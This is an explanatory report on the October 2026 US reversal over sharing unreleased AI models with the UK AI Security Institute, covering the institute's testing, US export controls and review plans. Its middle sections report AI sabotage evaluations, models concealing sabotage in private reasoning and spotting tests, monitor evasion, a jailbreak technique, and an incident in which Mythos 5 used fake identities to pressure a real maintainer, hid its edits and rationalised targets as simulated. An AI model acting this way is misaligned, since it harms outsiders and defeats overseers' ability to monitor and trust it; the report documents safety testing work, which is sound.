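# The US reversal on sharing unreleased AI models with the UK AI Security Institute (October 2026)

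## What is the UK AI Security Institute, and on what terms does it see unreleased models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. For more than two years, developers had been letting it examine some of these models before release. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed that decision.

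Most of what the public knows about both events comes from unnamed officials, often at second hand. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, and adds that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) is a Reuters story relaying the Telegraph's report. It notes that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to a request for comment. The White House's request alone could put British testing at risk because AISI has never had a right to the models it tests.

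### A testing body inside government

The idea for the institute dates from a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later told the New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads, in an article that The Star also ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government first set up a temporary team, called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then, within months, the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. On 26 October 2023 Sunak announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute. It launched on 2 November, the second day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. His technology secretary, Donelan (2023), wrote to a House of Lords committee about the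 change the same day, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*.

In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic research on making them safe, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The evaluations would cover four areas:

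- help that a model could give to people planning cyberattacks or building weapons
- harms to society, such as bias and manipulation
- the strength of a model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from assisting with dangerous tasks
- behaviour that might let a system escape human control

Ministers also said that the institute would not regulate, declare any system "safe", or take responsibility for decisions to release one. AISI therefore cannot stop a launch if it finds something alarming, and the developer decides how to respond.

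In February 2025, Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary in a Labour government, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better matched the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which it runs with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

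AISI was part of the science and technology department for its first two and a half years. In July 2026 the government broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The move brought AISI closer to the centre of government a couple of months before the quarrel with Washington. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, also attends cabinet. Henry de Zoete was the institute's director at the time of the September request. He had succeeded an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

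AISI is a small government body, though large for its field. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Two years later the New York Times put its workforce at roughly 100, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. AISI claims more than 100 technical staff on its website, and Narayan (2026) also spoke of over a hundred technical experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, so the newspaper's figure may leave some people out. Pay below the senior leadership goes up to £145,000 a year, far less than many recruits could earn at the companies whose models they test.

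The same New York Times article put the institute's government backing at £360 million, against about $10 million for its American counterpart in 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the American one covers a single year and the British one has no stated period, but the gap is still wide. In late October 2026, ahead of the annual budget, the government promised AISI a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

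### Promises in place of a legal duty

This funding does not give the institute a right to see any model. AISI's access began with a promise companies made at the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's summary of a session on the summit's last day, lists ten industry participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They joined ten governments and the European Union in recognising the importance of collaborating to test the next generation of models, and in acknowledging that testing should happen both before and after deployment.

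In the summary, the promise includes no deadline for handing over a model, no description of the version that testers should receive, and no penalty for a company that declines.

The participants also did not give Britain first access to any model. Under the summary, governments were to ensure that outsiders evaluated frontier models "developed within their countries", and to work with other governments "as appropriate". It also preserved every government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models used on its territory, wherever those models came from. Most of the companies on the list are American, so on a plain reading, Washington was already mainly responsible in 2023 for arranging tests of most frontier models, and Britain's part depended on cooperation.

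Agreements with individual companies came later. In February 2025, the government announced the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic, which it presented as a deal on AI opportunities to help the economy grow. In December 2025, the institute announced a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, which expanded an existing collaboration. Such a memorandum records what two parties intend to do and is not normally legally binding.

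For a long time, AISI got access to unreleased models through developers' goodwill alone. In February 2024, three months after its launch, it reported that it had begun testing models before deployment, and it tells job applicants that its staff have "priority access to top models". In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's computer networks. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. Two months later, in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before release.

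But a company that shares models voluntarily can stop, or be pressured to stop. AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* after the dispute had peaked. That spring, an MP had asked the government in the Commons whether relying on voluntary commitments was insufficient. In reply, the minister pointed to existing rules on AI "at the point of use" and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Rules at the point of use apply once people are using a product, so they give no one the power to demand an unreleased model.

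### What access consists of

"Access" can mean several different things, and a tester who has one kind may lack the others.

The most basic kind of access is an interface, where the model stays on the developer's computers and the testers send it questions or tasks and read its replies. This allows a good deal of testing. The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. It refused their direct questions, but after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it produced a list of materials and a recipe. This kind of test, which measures how well a model's safeguards hold, is called red-teaming, after the military practice of having one's own side play the attacker.

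Testing a model with its safeguards on is a poor way to measure what the model underneath can do. If a model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the tester learns that the refusal works, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. To find that out, the tester needs the developer to supply a version with some or all of its safeguards switched off. This matters to a government because attackers may get around the safeguards in ways that testers did not find. The department's founding paper had already listed the danger that evaluators would underestimate a system as a subject for the institute's research.

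The third ingredient, and the one where AISI is weakest, is information about what data went into the model, how the developer trained it and what the company's own tests found. According to the New York Times, AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. They may therefore know little about the origins of a model's behaviour, even after studying it at length.

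The value of each kind of access depends on when testers get it. Pre-release testing, also called pre-deployment testing, takes place before the developer makes a model available to customers. If testers find a hole in the safeguards at that stage, the company can close it before anyone outside can use it. AISI's red team shares its results with developers, who try to fix the problem and report back. If testers find the same hole after the model is on sale, customers, some of them perhaps hostile, already have the faulty version.

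Early access is also harder to replace. Once a model is on general sale, a British official could open an account and test the public version without the developer's help, though not a version with its safeguards off. Before release, only the developer can grant access. The same is true after a restricted release, in which the developer supplies a model only to organisations it has approved, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A government that has not been approved may be unable to test the model for months after its release.

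The department expected to do part of its work on social harms after a model's release, when it would have data on how people use the system and reports of incidents, neither of which exists before then. The argument for testing before release is much stronger for weapons and cyberattacks, where a single misuse could do great damage.

### The American counterpart

The United States set up its own body at almost the same time. President Biden's 2023 executive order led to a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that sets measurement standards. Under President Trump the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The new name dropped the word "safety", and observers expected its work to shift from safety towards speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White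 House pivots toward safety*. The centre kept testing models, however, and evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek. Later in 2026 it changed its name again, to CAISSI.

The British and American institutes worked as partners while both still had "safety" in their names. On 2 April 2024 the British institute announced an agreement with the American one to test advanced models jointly, share research, exchange staff and share access to models. Sharing access went beyond an ordinary research partnership, because a model held by one government might reach the other. In May 2024 the British institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work closely with the Americans.

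The two governments' institutes then tested two models together before deployment, without either having to wait for the other to finish. They published their evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, and their evaluation of o1, an OpenAI model that worked through problems at length before answering, on 18 December. The White House's position in September 2026, that American tests should come first and foreign ones afterwards, departed from that practice.

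Much less is known about joint work since then. AISI's list of announcements includes both of the 2024 tests but no further joint evaluation of a named model with the Americans through the end of 2025. It also lists an international exercise in July 2025 on methods for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), but the short description does not name the countries that took part. The two governments may have kept exchanging results without announcing it, since AISI keeps much of its research private and shares some of it only with certain government agencies and companies.

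The public record for 2026 shows each of them dealing with the companies separately. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release. It had also renegotiated Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2024 partnerships to match the Trump administration's AI plan. The US government thus had its own arrangements for early testing with the companies whose goodwill AISI relied on.

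## What does the institute do with early access, and what has it found?

By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its simplest tests are two private sets of questions, one on chemistry and one on biology, which cover general knowledge, experimental design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates in biology average 40 to 50% on the biology set. A model first outscored them in 2024, and later models have done so by a wide margin.

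A high score on such a test shows that a model can supply information a weapon-maker would need, but not that it could guide a beginner through the work. Cyberattacks are easier to test directly, because testers can build a network, have the model attack it and see how far it gets.

### How a cyber test works

AISI's shorter cyber tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, a format that security specialists also use for training and competitions. Testers hide a piece of information, the flag, in a system with a weakness. The model has to find and exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. The puzzles come in four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. Each one tests a narrow skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI runs each puzzle several times and reports the average, because a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

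A real intruder has to combine many such skills, so AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where it tests whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack by itself.

In both kinds of test, AISI usually switches off the developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do.

The results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments of a few characters each. AISI caps a puzzle at 2.5 million tokens when comparing models over the years, and allows up to 100 million on a range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that recent models would probably do better with more tokens. A test therefore shows the least that a model can do, and testers with only a few days before launch may underestimate the model.

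AISI also tests the safeguards themselves. In February 2026 it published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards on many different requests, and reported that the technique worked against the best-defended systems. In July it described early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to watch their own AI agents for misbehaviour. Customers never see those monitors, so AISI can test them only if a company gives it access.

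Testing an unreleased American model gives a government some warning of what criminals may be able to download within the year. In July 2026 AISI compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. The open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so each month of delay in testing shortens the warning.

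In the same month, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American models on cyber capability. The two governments could still test models together and publish the results, at least when the model was not an American company's.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in pre-release tests the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

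The harder test was The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that the attack would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI concluded little from the failure because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections.

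A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, luck could account for some of the rise from three to six. Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real change, since no model had completed it before. The improvement also shows a weakness of pre-release testing. A developer may keep working on a model after handing it over, and customers may then get a more capable version than the one tested.

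AISI cautioned that the ranges behind these scores had no active defenders and lacked defensive software that real networks often have. The model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and it started each attack with access to the network. In April AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but that it was not yet clear how well it would do against well-defended ones. The institute planned new ranges with monitoring and active defenders.

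The problem with the puzzles was that they were becoming too easy. AISI rates each puzzle by how long a human expert would need, then estimates the longest puzzle that a model would solve 80% of the time. In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. Mythos Preview solved the six longest puzzles, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the 2.5-million-token cap, so AISI could no longer measure how much further the model's abilities went. Its estimates at that length are also rough, because it had timed few humans on those six puzzles.

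Few outsiders could run such checks under the restricted release. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) wrote that views of the model ranged from marketing hype to a major shift in AI, and credited AISI's results with balancing the two. AISI argued in 2024 that a government tester has a further advantage because it can use national security information in its tests.

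### Would a model sabotage its work?

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including safety research. A model that secretly sabotaged this work could make its successors less safe, and the company might not notice. To look for such behaviour, AISI tests models in simulations where they act as research assistants inside a frontier AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports an earlier round of tests, which included a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI found no sabotage in that round, but the models often refused to help with safety research.

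The next round, in April 2026, used 297 scenarios. AISI tested pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with two older Claude models, and published the results in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. In the first test, each model carried out a whole research task alone. None of the four sabotaged the work, and the two new models almost never refused to do it.

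In the second test, AISI used another AI system to write the opening of a sabotage attempt, then presented it to the model being tested as that model's own earlier work. A well-behaved model would notice the problem and correct it. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 0%.

Mythos Preview was also more likely to disguise what it was doing. AISI looked at cases where the model carried on and the earlier work already contained reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of them, Mythos Preview discussed sabotage in its private reasoning while presenting the work to the user as harmless. The older models did this in 5 to 8% of such cases, and AISI could not explain the difference.

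AISI treats the second test as less direct evidence, since a model in real use may never inherit a half-finished sabotage attempt. A more serious weakness of both tests is that all four models, when asked, could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The absence of sabotage is encouraging, but it does not show how these models would behave inside a company.

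AISI received another Anthropic model before its release in June 2026. Anthropic released the model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

AISI found that the model's sabotage succeeded more than 60% of the time against a weak monitor, which did little better than guessing at spotting it, according to the company Digital Applied (2026), which summarised the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model). Testers normally tell a model to attempt sabotage in tests of this kind, so the figure probably measures the model's skill at sabotage rather than its inclination to attempt it. A stronger monitor might have caught much more.

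Cases in which AISI's results changed a release are harder to find. Developers do try to fix the safeguard flaws AISI reports. But in its posts on Mythos Preview, AISI names no change that Anthropic made because of the tests, and Anthropic had already restricted the model before the results came out. The clearest changes by a developer came in August 2026, after several cyber tests, including one of AISI's, had gone wrong.

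### The July 2026 incident

AISI had some warning that its agents might not stay within their limits. In April 2026 an agent it had placed in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems, identified the organisation running it and a human operator. On 21 July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A week later, on 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The traffic came from a routine evaluation that compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

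Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained attempt by Mythos 5 to solve its challenge by getting harmful code into a public software project unrelated to the test. The model created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

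AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that, in several cases, human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it. Scientific American reported that AISI considered the Mythos 5 sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

The activity had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had deliberately given the models open internet access and switched off their cyber classifiers, so no agent needed to break out of its sandbox, and none did.

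AISI accepted that its own choices had contributed. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had judged that risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit the judgement quickly enough. Its general security monitoring caught the problem only afterwards, because AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation. It also had not told the agents to avoid interfering with outsiders. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty prompt explains only part of what happened, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

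After these admissions, AISI promised tighter network controls on its cyber ranges, monitoring that could block an action as it happened, and checks that every task had a legitimate solution. Staff now have to justify internet access each time. AISI also searched about 40,000 records of past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes and the remaining work.

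Anthropic responded that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about evaluating capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On 30 July, the company had disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cyber tests, and it later found a fourth. In those cases, a misconfiguration had left internet access open in test environments built by an outside partner.

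Anthropic then paused all external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. By 31 August it had resumed them under new conditions, which it set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm beforehand that the challenge has a solution, keep the models off the internet by default, state plainly what is out of bounds, and monitor each run live. As worded, the pause and the conditions applied to AISI as well as private testers. Anthropic paused the testing for safety reasons, weeks before news broke of the White House's request.

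### The investigations that followed

On 23 October AISI published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did during the incident. The model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it had only mistaken them for characters, better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation in a simulator with no internet access. They restarted the model just before it submitted the harmful code and edited the summary of earlier work it would continue from. Their edits, up to 16 of them, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

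After about four edits, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered correctly that continuing would harm a real person and fell outside the task. But when they let it resume the task, it continued anyway. With all 16 edits in place, it continued in all 25 runs. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced that to 3 of 25.

The model had poor grounds for calling the maintainer simulated. It often cited signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many real programmers do. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers observed led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which gave the model a reason to carry on. The researchers called this "motivated reasoning" and thought the most likely motive was to complete the task.

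In September Anthropic had reached a similar view of a separate incident involving Mythos 5, one of the four incidents it had found itself. The model had also kept going there after researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, but it stopped when the evidence became unambiguous. That assessment did not cover the AISI incident. Anthropic has since published its own analysis of the AISI incident, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, who shared findings with the company as they worked. AISI was also giving the records to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

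Faulty reasoning of this kind can also cause a monitor to miss dangerous behaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed its Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described the targets as simulated. This is more troubling than AISI's result against a weak monitor in June, since Anthropic had designed these monitors to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

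AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models, including the newest from Anthropic, did so in 1% of runs or fewer.

The newer Anthropic models' low scores may overstate how well they behave, because these models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that AISI was testing their conduct. The researchers could not tell whether the models behave better or are only better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model's reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated. It might therefore act differently on a real network.

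Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this. Anthropic, which has that information, investigated the faulty reasoning in its own incident and found no single root cause. It found examples of such reasoning in its training records, but they had not become more common as training went on, which is some evidence against AISI's suspicion.

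## How did the White House come to have a say in who sees new American models?

When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, he wanted to regulate AI less and sell more American AI abroad. He revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*). In July 2025 he created a programme to offer allies ready-made packages of American infrastructure, tools and models (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The federal government continued to test new models under agreements made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

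Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 unsettled this policy. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* identifies the hacking abilities of that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst. Within weeks, White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not be able to block them, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

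CAISI's 5 May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were an early version of that idea. Developers may give the centre models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The companies signed voluntarily, and no reported term let CAISI delay a launch or limit what a developer showed to foreign testers.

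### The June executive order

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly made the decision after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Accounts differ on how much the order changed before he signed it on 2 June. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) described the May version as broader, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the two nearly identical.

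An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and this one requires nothing of developers. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, would use it to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

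Within the same 60 days, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model in development was covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to select "trusted partners" for early access

In the text, the 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The government would therefore see a model before any other early user or the public.

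The order does not mention foreign governments. Its stated purpose for early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which fits an American bank or power company better than a British testing institute. AISI might still qualify as a trusted partner, but under the order's wording it would get access only after the US government. A developer that stayed out of the framework could give AISI a model at any time.

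The order also contains the administration's promise not to create a licensing regime. It says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves any authority departments have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department invoked such authority.

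### The export-control directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received an "is-informed" letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. This kind of letter notifies an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

The letter required a licence to send either model abroad, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign national in the United States. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

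The directive applied to allies and adversaries alike, so it covered British officials. Yet AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement of this kind, regardless of country or use, unprecedented.

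The government and the company disagreed about why this had happened. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, but said it had received only verbal evidence of one. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

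According to Digital Today, an unnamed official told The Information that the government had acted because Anthropic refused to fix vulnerabilities. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before release and approved its launch. If so, official approval before a launch did little to protect a company from government action afterwards.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, would not confirm this at a House hearing in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed it to an evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and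 did not need to.

Anthropic and the US government were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites this history in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

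The department's legal authority was also in doubt. The department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But customers normally use a model over the internet without receiving a copy. Mayer Brown pointed out that the export-control bureau had treated such remote access to software as outside its rules in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was even considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

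Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. British employees of these organisations could use Mythos 5 again, but the British government apparently still could not. Fable 5 stayed under the original controls, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

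On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said the department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

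Though short, the episode alarmed foreign governments and users. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". The British think tank Chatham House, in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), called American policy on these models volatile and said it undercut global safety.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped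 in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. In its public announcement, it said only that these partners' participation "has been shared with the government". But Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

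According to WIRED's article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it. Its executives said they could not share details of how the White House made its decisions. Being foreign did not by itself exclude a customer, and OpenAI planned to add some international partners the following week.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a general launch (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

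The official was right about the law, since no licence requirement applied to GPT-5.6. But OpenAI held the model back for about two weeks because the government asked, and it had said openly that it would have preferred a general launch.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had directed the Treasury to set up. It collects reports of security flaws, checks them and helps decide which to fix first. The White House (2026) announced it as a partnership with industry to protect critical infrastructure, with no role in deciding who could use a model.

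Three days later, CNBC reported that the administration was taking over that decision. Anthropic had been choosing which organisations could use Mythos for security work through its Project Glasswing programme, and OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak. Both companies' partner lists would now need government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relayed the CNBC report. A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that companies took part voluntarily and that the government did not approve releases.

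The claim that Gold Eagle would approve partners is weakly supported. Quartz (2026) attributes it to one unnamed person, and the order doesn't give the clearinghouse that job. Under a separate part of the order, developers and the government would choose partners together.

There is better evidence that Washington was influencing the lists in some way. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had a list of approved organisations attached, and OpenAI was sending in customers' names the same week. If CNBC's sources were right, a foreign organisation seeking early access through either programme would need American approval as well as the company's invitation.

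### The August review plan

The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August. A White House official said they had finished the voluntary framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with those three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The White House decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know its terms only through unnamed sources.

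Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework leaves out open-weight models, though *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies it might include them later.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, reported that a submitted model would stay in a high-security environment during the review of up to 30 days, with detailed logs of who used it. Employees' access would also be limited, which Nolan took to mean the developer's own staff. These rules might make it hard for a company to let testers in London work on the model during the review.

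Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This helps the American reviewers, because they test something near the finished product. But if AISI had to wait for the American review to finish, it would have little time before the launch unless the company postponed it.

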